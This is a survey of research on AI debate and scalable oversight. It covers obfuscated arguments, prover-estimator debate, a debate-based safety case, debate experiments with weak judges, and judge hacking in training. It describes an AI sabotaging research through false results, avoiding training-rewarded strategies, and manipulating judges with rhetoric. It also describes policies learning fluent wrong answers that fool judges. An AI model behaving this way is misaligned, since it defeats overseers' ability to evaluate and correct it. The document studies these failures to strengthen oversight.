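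The human judge is the most doubtful part of the analogy. If the judge already believes Alice's false claim, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest using a majority vote of several judges, or selecting people who are less prone to this bias. They argue that above some level of judging ability, only the models' capability limits debate, but they do not know whether people reach that level.

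Specialist language might be less of an obstacle. If Alice and Bob agree that all forgetful functors are unique, that all left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, a judge who knows none of these terms can still infer that the free functor is unique. But Irving and colleagues wonder whether people can reliably make such checks, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only appears logical.

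The judge's mistakes also accumulate from one check to the next, as errors do in amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the same problem in a setting where a single model defends an answer. Each extra check raises the chance of rejecting a false claim, but also the chance of rejecting a true one.

A developer can check for one sign of an unresolved debate without knowing the correct answer, by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If the opinion keeps swinging to whoever spoke last instead of settling, the debate has not resolved the question.

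### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano identified a deeper problem, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A long argument can be false even though neither debater can find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits Barnes with an example about whether a number is prime.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. To win, he has to say which range contains a factor, and no known practical method can do this for a number this long. If he guesses, he has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

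Alice does not know where the flaw is either, so she could not reveal it if asked. The judge also cannot rule for Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because if the number really were prime, Alice could make the same argument and Bob the same complaint.

There are short proofs that the number is not prime, and Bob could present one if the rules let him make his own argument. But Alice chooses how to divide the argument, and Bob has to attack one of her parts. Debate's central claim fails in such cases, because Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false but refuting it takes far more work than arguing for it. Saunders and colleagues found a possible everyday counterpart in a model that was better at detecting flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws.

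### Requiring an argument that both sides can retrace

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with the problem by restricting the arguments. The protocol must let the honest debater win from either side using only a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater can use any amount.

The motivating example is a long legal contract written by a model. One misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read the whole contract for every training example would be too expensive. The model therefore also produces a record of the reasoning that supports each passage. Most steps in the reasoning follow fixed rules, but some require human judgment, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous.

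If the reasoning takes T steps and needs an amount S of memory, the theorem gives these costs, ignoring constant factors:

- The honest debater does about T × log T work.
- The judge's side of the protocol does about S × log T work.
- People make a fixed number of judgments, however large T is.

With about a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the debaters can narrow their dispute to one step in about 20 rounds before asking a person about it. The amount of work is similar to that in the sum example.

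The theorem also covers people who do not always give the same answer. The honest debater then has to win with a probability above one half, and repeating the debate reduces the remaining uncertainty. If the debates are independent and each has a two-in-three chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority verdict of 11 debates is right 88 percent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of this main theorem that the proof checker Lean can verify.

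The second debater is essential because many theorems about a single prover no longer hold when the computation depends on a black box. Human judgment is a black box in this sense, since it gives answers but nobody can inspect its workings. Two competing provers make efficient checking possible again.

During training, the models predict what a person would say about each step, and real people answer only the few questions that the judge's side asks. Once the model is in use, nobody makes any judgments, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

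This approach avoids the prime number trick because Alice must be able to carry out every step of her argument. She could never check a 600-digit number against all its possible factors. If she ran the standard test for primes instead, Bob could run it too and point to the first error in her record.

The proposal requires models to be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could judge correct if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a key limitation. The sceptics' objection to amplification, that some expert thinking does not divide into parts, therefore applies to debate too.

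### Putting a probability on each part

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the same three researchers changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides the question into parts and answers each one. Bob, the estimator, now states the probability that each answer is right instead of having to find the false one. Alice may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low.

The rewards work roughly like bets at Bob's odds. In a simplified version with one round, Alice challenges one of Bob's estimates, and the judge finds out whether the part it refers to is true. If Bob said 99 percent and Alice said "too low", she gains 0.01 if the part is true and loses 0.99 if it is false.

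Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. Bob gives each part a probability of 99 percent. If Alice picks a part at random and says "too low", her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She gains nothing on average by saying "too high" either, unless she knows something about the flaw's location that Bob does not. If all 100 parts have to be true and Bob treats them as independent, his estimates imply only a 37 percent chance that the whole argument is correct, so Alice has not established her conclusion and no longer benefits from not knowing where the flaw is.

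The full protocol has several rounds, because a challenged part may need its own argument, and it gives rewards in every round. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's estimate will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With 100 parts, the error is at most 0.0001.

Small errors can still add up. Suppose all 100 parts are true, Alice knows it, and Bob again gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, so Alice gains little by challenging one, but together they lower the estimated probability that the conclusion is true from 100 to 37 percent. Bob could defeat an honest argument this way with very little penalty.

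The proof therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the parts do not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs every part to be true is unstable, while one decided by the majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence is much more stable. If each piece is right 70 percent of the time, lowering that to 69 percent leaves the majority almost certain to be right.

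Under its assumptions, the protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. But an honest Alice must find a stable argument for each true conclusion, and some true conclusions may not have one. In the prime number example, an argument that covers every range of factors would be unstable even if the number were prime, so she would need a different proof.

In an online discussion of the requirements for such a proof, Irving also lists "A-provability", meaning that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without this requirement, one could rewrite a problem mathematically so that it always appears to have plenty of independent evidence. The argument would then be formally stable but rest on claims that Alice could not answer correctly.

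Stability is a clearer condition than "the argument is sound" because it identifies what could go wrong. A developer could vary the probabilities in a particular argument and see how much the conclusion changes. It is much harder to establish in advance that every question a model will face has a stable argument.

### How much the judge has to read

Even if honest debaters can win, a debate may take too much of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied what they call debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

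Their main technique is cross-examination. In the sum example, Alice would write down all 1,023 additions at once, and Bob would use ten bits to name one that is wrong. The judge would check only that addition, instead of the ten required in the earlier version.

The general version treats the computation as a circuit made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, so

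bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. With a trillion gates, the judge reads only 43 bits of a debate in which Alice has to write a trillion values.

If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge also has to read at least about log₂ n bits, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random does not lower this minimum much. The paper's conclusion gives 20 as the number needed however complex the problem is, but the number guaranteed to be enough depends on the size of the circuit and can be higher.

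The researchers also proved that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class consists of PSPACE plus problems that become solvable when the judge receives a fixed set of hints for each input length. The judge therefore needs to read very little to settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently in the original theory.

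Reading fewer bits saves human effort only indirectly, because a single bit might record whether a contract clause is fair, which could take a lawyer a day to decide. How many such judgments a debate requires is one of the paper's open questions. The proofs also return to assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they do not show that the 2025 protocol needs equally little reading. Nobody has shown that debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

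### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) to work out what such an argument would require if a developer used debate to train a model to be honest. The sketch concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument depends on at least the following conditions.

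| Condition | Why it matters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People give good answers to the questions that reach them | These answers determine which debater wins | Assumed in the proofs |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | Otherwise, dishonesty could be the best strategy | Proved for an idealised protocol if arguments are stable; untested at scale |
| Training explores enough strategies | The proofs concern the best strategies, which training may not find | Assumed |
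| Serious harm would take many bad actions | Training will leave some errors | Depends on how people use the system |

Better theorems cannot show that the condition about human answers holds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. If people share a false belief about a step, the protocol will train the models to argue in line with that belief.

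The condition on training is just as important, and Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could undermine it. Both models learn to be honest, gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to. A model might also deliberately avoid trying the strategies that training would reward, and so keep its behaviour from changing.

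Even successful training would leave a model that is only close to the best strategy, and nobody has shown that such a model would be nearly honest. The risk therefore depends partly on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, the errors are independent, and the model takes 10,000 actions. The expected number of bad actions is ten, so serious harm is extremely unlikely if it takes 100 bad actions and almost certain if it takes one. A model that coordinates its bad actions would break the assumption of independence.

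The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". So far, it has mainly been useful for showing which research is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because they mostly justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in industries where failures can kill people use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most, since much of the sketch's argument is about how to train the system.

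### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of amplification, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and the later proofs, argued about alignment for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by stating beliefs and using the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said he expects aligning superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving was by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, and they also discussed how its work might help.

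Yudkowsky's position could be right even if every theorem about debate is correct. Even with a proof that honest debaters can win, a company could still collect careless human judgments, fail to notice that its training has failed, or go ahead with a release when the argument for safety is weak. Better theory can reduce how much an institution has to get right, for example by showing that people need to judge only a few steps, but the institution still has to do the rest.

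An older disagreement is over whether a judge can safely read what a very capable model writes. The 2018 debate paper cites Yudkowsky's 2002 argument that such an AI might persuade a person to do something dangerous through text alone. Irving and colleagues replied that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough. If statements are short, manipulation would take several of them, and the opposing debater could win by exposing the attempt. This is an advantage over a single adviser, who has no opponent to interrupt. But the opponent has to recognise the manipulation while the judge is still willing to listen. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that if debate is safe only because the models happen to stay honest during training, it probably would not withstand a large change in their behaviour.

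Irving does not find the existing evidence on obfuscated arguments reassuring. He wrote in the online discussion that experiments since the original work, on debate and other oversight methods, have been too weak to detect the problem. For example, a debate about a short story may never produce an argument long enough to hide a flaw from both sides. He hopes to see more experiments with human participants, and datasets built specifically to elicit obfuscated arguments.

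## Debate between fixed models: when it helps a weak judge

Most debate experiments involve no training. Researchers prompt existing models to argue and measure how often a weaker judge reaches the correct verdict. This can show whether the arguments give the judge useful information, but not what debaters would learn to do if they were rewarded for winning.

### Consultancy as a baseline

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer with no opponent and takes questions from the judge. The consultant must defend the correct answer in half of the sessions and a wrong one in the other half. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF with raters who cannot tell true from false.

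Forcing the consultant to defend wrong answers makes debate look better by comparison. Suppose the consultant answers 80 percent of questions correctly and the judge always accepts the answer the consultant defends. The judge is then right 80 percent of the time if the consultant defends its own answers, but only 50 percent of the time if a coin toss decides which answer it defends. A debate that brings the judge to 65 percent looks like a 15-point improvement over the coin-toss version, although the judge would be right more often if it accepted the consultant's own answers.

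Some later studies therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But the 80 percent in the example depends on the model defending what it believes, and an overseer cannot assume that it will.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

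In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges answered hard questions about a science-fiction story that they had not read but the debaters had. The debaters could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

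In 52 percent of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better. In 46 percent of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which would happen less often with a more skilled debater. But when GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were equally accurate with debate and consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between language models helped judges. A relatively strong judge who could not read the text reached 75.6 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5 percent for a judge who could read it. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the best. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while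 more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. The models already argued well for correct answers, so a consultant's gains came mostly when it argued for wrong ones, whereas in a debate the opponent also became more persuasive.

When a debater's only advantage over the judge is access to a text the judge can't see, the debater can win by finding the right quotation. But an overseer of a very capable model may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

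### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with and without information hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none.

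Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train and select models to answer questions directly more than to judge debates. Debate did better in their comparison with open consultancy. A consultant who had chosen a wrong answer convinced the judge as often as one who had chosen the right answer. When an opponent had to argue for the other answer, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices and rejected only a few more of the right ones.

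### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their version, a proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

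The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can reward a judge who accepts everything. For correct solutions, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 score for correct solutions and its F1 score for incorrect ones. If 61 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all is 61 percent accurate. Its F1 is 0.76 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38, or 38 points.

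The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, how much the judge's macro-F1 gained from debate, and how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
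| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

A simpler judge prompt halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. The gains across the three successful pairings therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

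Debate helped mostly by making the judge reject more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards flawed work.

### A better critic, and a judge who checks

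According to Elasky and colleagues, a pairing must meet two conditions to gain. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. The three pairings that gained met both conditions. The other two met neither, because the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

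The condition is stricter than the common assumption that checking is easier than producing. In every pairing, the debater was better at verifying solutions than at writing them. Debate still failed in two pairings because the judge could already verify about as well as the critic.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. A single critique was therefore enough, although the longer exchange might still be useful in training. On code, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant used as much computation as a debate but still worked less well.

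The researchers caution that five pairings are too few to establish a law, though they can support a hypothesis. The two parts of the condition either both held or both failed in each pairing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Both may reflect how capable the models are.

Before relying on debate, a developer could test the critic and judge by having them classify solutions to problems with known answers and then reading the judge's reasoning.

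### Does the judge check, or follow the critic?

The figures on checking cover only correct verdicts. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) also covers cases where the critic was wrong. The judge paired with Qwen3.5-122B had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of the drop occurs because critics tend to err on harder problems. Even so, the researchers conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" it.

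If so, the arrangement is only as trustworthy as the critic, and nothing in these experiments gave the critic a reason to mislead. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, said the method sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, and that scalable oversight needs tests with an adversary. The researchers agreed that their version is not adversarial and plan to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial versions. Another reader noted that the debater and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

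Michael also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who accept about as often as they reject, which debate encourages. The researchers calculated that this could explain about 1 point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings.

The update added mathematics, bringing the total to five successes in eight combinations of models and task. The macro-F1 scores show that the choice of baseline matters for mathematics too.

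| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

All three judges did worse with a consultant's argument than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss pairing counts as a success because debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge would have done just as well with no debate. Debate improved on the solution alone only in the larger Qwen pairing, by 5 points. In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, debate improved on the solution alone by 15 to 19 points, so those results do not depend on consultancy being a weak baseline.

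### People and models with mistaken beliefs

A human judge often has an opinion before the debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants to study whether debate could correct such opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three short turns.

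Debate raised the number of human judges who answered correctly from 38 of 92 (41.3 percent) to 53 (57.6 percent). Consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start below chance and so had more room to improve. The groups' final accuracies alone do not show that debate is better, because they differ by 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8.

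Having several people read the same debate and then vote worked best. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judgments, so a developer could use confidence to decide which human judgments to train on.

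Results for model judges varied. The researchers tested the judges unmodified and with a true or false belief about the topic written into the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after debate.

| Judge | No added belief | Belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
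| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Only three of these gains are statistically significant, those of GPT-5.2 without an added belief and of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent without an added belief. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast with people. Without an added belief, the larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. With an added belief, they started near 50 percent, as people did, but a model that sticks to a belief stated in its prompt may be following an instruction rather than evaluating the arguments.

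An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helps people with different starting beliefs. Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy, but the benefit was larger for people with mainstream views.

### Rhetoric that works on human judges

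The debaters in these studies had no special training in manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, with one model accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

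The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick. Those participants chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

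For comparison, Carro and colleagues' human judges scored about 8 points above guessing after debate. If rhetoric gave dishonest debaters a similar advantage there, it would cancel that benefit. But the tasks are very different, and Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

The experiment also left out the main protection that debate offers, which is the opponent's chance to respond. To isolate each trick, the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never got to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. The results show that human judges are vulnerable to rhetoric, but not how vulnerable they would be if the other side could respond to it.

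Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63 percent) than when it spoke second (41 percent). That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference might partly reflect which stories were easier. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing each debate in both orders.

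### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the incentive to persuade in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The models looked for the crux, the specific premise or step on which their disagreement depended, instead of defending their answers. After each turn, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns, and a weak judge then gave a verdict.

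The judges averaged 19.6 percent alone, 49.2 percent after debate and 62.1 percent after disagreement resolution. They averaged 57.0 percent after reading two independent explanations, so debate was worse than no interaction between the models. In a comparison across judges of different ability, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with stronger ones, who could apparently learn more from debate.

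The weakest judges benefit because they have little left to decide. Jiang and colleagues' analysis amounts to

judge's accuracy ≈ P(models agree on the right answer) + q × P(models still disagree),

where q is how often the judge picks the right answer from two. In a debate the models never agree, so accuracy is roughly q. In disagreement resolution, they agreed at least 96 percent of the time. If they agree on the right answer in 60 percent of cases and still disagree in 4 percent, a judge who guesses scores 62 percent and a perfect judge only 64.

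One of the judges accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. This makes the method closer to delegation than to oversight, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. Even honest models can fall into what the paper calls an agreement trap, where the model with the right answer abandons it. A judge who always took the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved. A developer might not know which model is stronger on a new task, but estimating that is much easier than estimating the correct answer to every question.

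### Debates as study material for a weak teacher

Debate can also improve the labels in weak-to-strong training. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), a weak teacher read the closing explanations of two debating models before labelling science questions for the student. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained the teacher on debates in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

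Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each answer for three turns. The researchers added the transcript to the question and trained Qwen-7B, the teacher, to give the correct label. They trained four such teachers, each on different debates about the same questions. They then averaged the teachers' predictions to label new examples for the student, another Qwen-14B. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by PGR.

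| Task | Ordinary teacher | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 0.44, 0.76 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 0.51, 0.69 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 0.30, 0.57 |
| Anthropic preferences | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.35, 0.70 |

The teacher and ceiling are only 2 to 4 points apart, so these increases in PGR amount to about one point of accuracy or less. On the preference data, where guessing scores 50 percent, even the ceiling model learned almost nothing, so a student with a PGR of 0.70 does no better than guessing.

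Most of the benefit came from combining teachers that had read different debates. With one debate-trained teacher, PGR rose by at most 0.09 over ordinary labels and did not rise on the preference data. Four teachers trained on the same debates did only slightly better than one. Lang and colleagues suggest that a small model cannot make full use of a long argument. Longer debates did not help, because after three turns the 14-billion-parameter debaters lost track of the transcript and their instructions.

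## Training a stronger model against a weaker judge, with and without debate

A judge that is good enough to grade a fixed set of answers may not be good enough to train against, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Experiments that use a judge without an opposing debater show how much damage this does and what a debater would have to prevent.

### A fixed judge with no opponent

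Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters served as judges, in 12 pairings of judge and policy (the model being trained). The judge received a problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The judge stayed fixed during training.

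Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on 200 new problems never rose more than 3.7 points (about one standard error) above its starting level, and in most pairings it ended below that level. The table shows the smaller policy before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
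| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

All seven judges are larger than this policy, so judge hacking doesn't require a judge that is smaller than the model it supervises.

The wrong solutions that judges accepted were mostly fluent and ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly found that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the hardest to exploit, gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

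Wang also trained both policies with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains why its accuracy had stayed flat. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so it may have been unable to learn much from such short training with any reward.

A developer watching accuracy during training could have missed the problem, because accuracy on the training problems rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy gained 23 points by step 50 when it chose its words with some randomness, as it did in training. When it always chose the most probable next word, it gained only 3.5 points, which could be chance. It had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured.

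### The judge's skill or the capability gap

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If reward hacking depends on this gap between judge and policy, a judge that works today will fail as policies improve. Wang argues that the judge's own skill may matter more, in which case a good judge could remain useful for longer.

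To compare the two accounts, Wang measures a judge's skill by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The gap also takes in the policy's accuracy before training:

gap = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)).

A larger gap means the judge is further ahead of the policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller policy's solutions, and that policy's accuracy was 0.33, so the gap in log-odds is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. The gap between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy is 1.49.

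Damage is the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, divided by the largest possible rise. The 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 26.5 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86 percent later, so the damage is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81.

With this judge, the damage reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7-billion-parameter judge against the larger policy, and it levelled off about twice as high. If the gap between policy and judge determined how quickly the damage grew, it should have taken at least as long to reach 0.3 with this judge. A second comparison of this kind gave a similar result.

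Even so, 12 pairings are too few to settle the dispute. For any one policy, the formula's second term is constant, so the gap ranks that policy's judges in the same order as AUC. Only a comparison between policies can distinguish the two accounts, and Wang had two policies. Across all 12 pairings, the damage had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger.

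The experiment didn't test a judge clearly weaker than the model it judged, which is the case that matters most for oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5 percent, compared with the policy's 61 percent). Size is also a poor guide to a judge's skill. When three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were paired with the smaller policy, the damage levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

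### Judges that answer first

Changing the procedure can help more than using a larger judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train on those verdicts. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20 percent.

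The difference between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 80 percent here. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy started at 84 percent, and the difference was 9 points out of a possible 16. Judge hacking can therefore widen the difference most on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

A better judge and a panel of judges both still accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 77 percent of them, and a panel of three judges from different model families, who all had to agree, accepted 55 percent. The original judge still accepted 71.9 percent when told to work out the problem for itself with the policy's answer in view.

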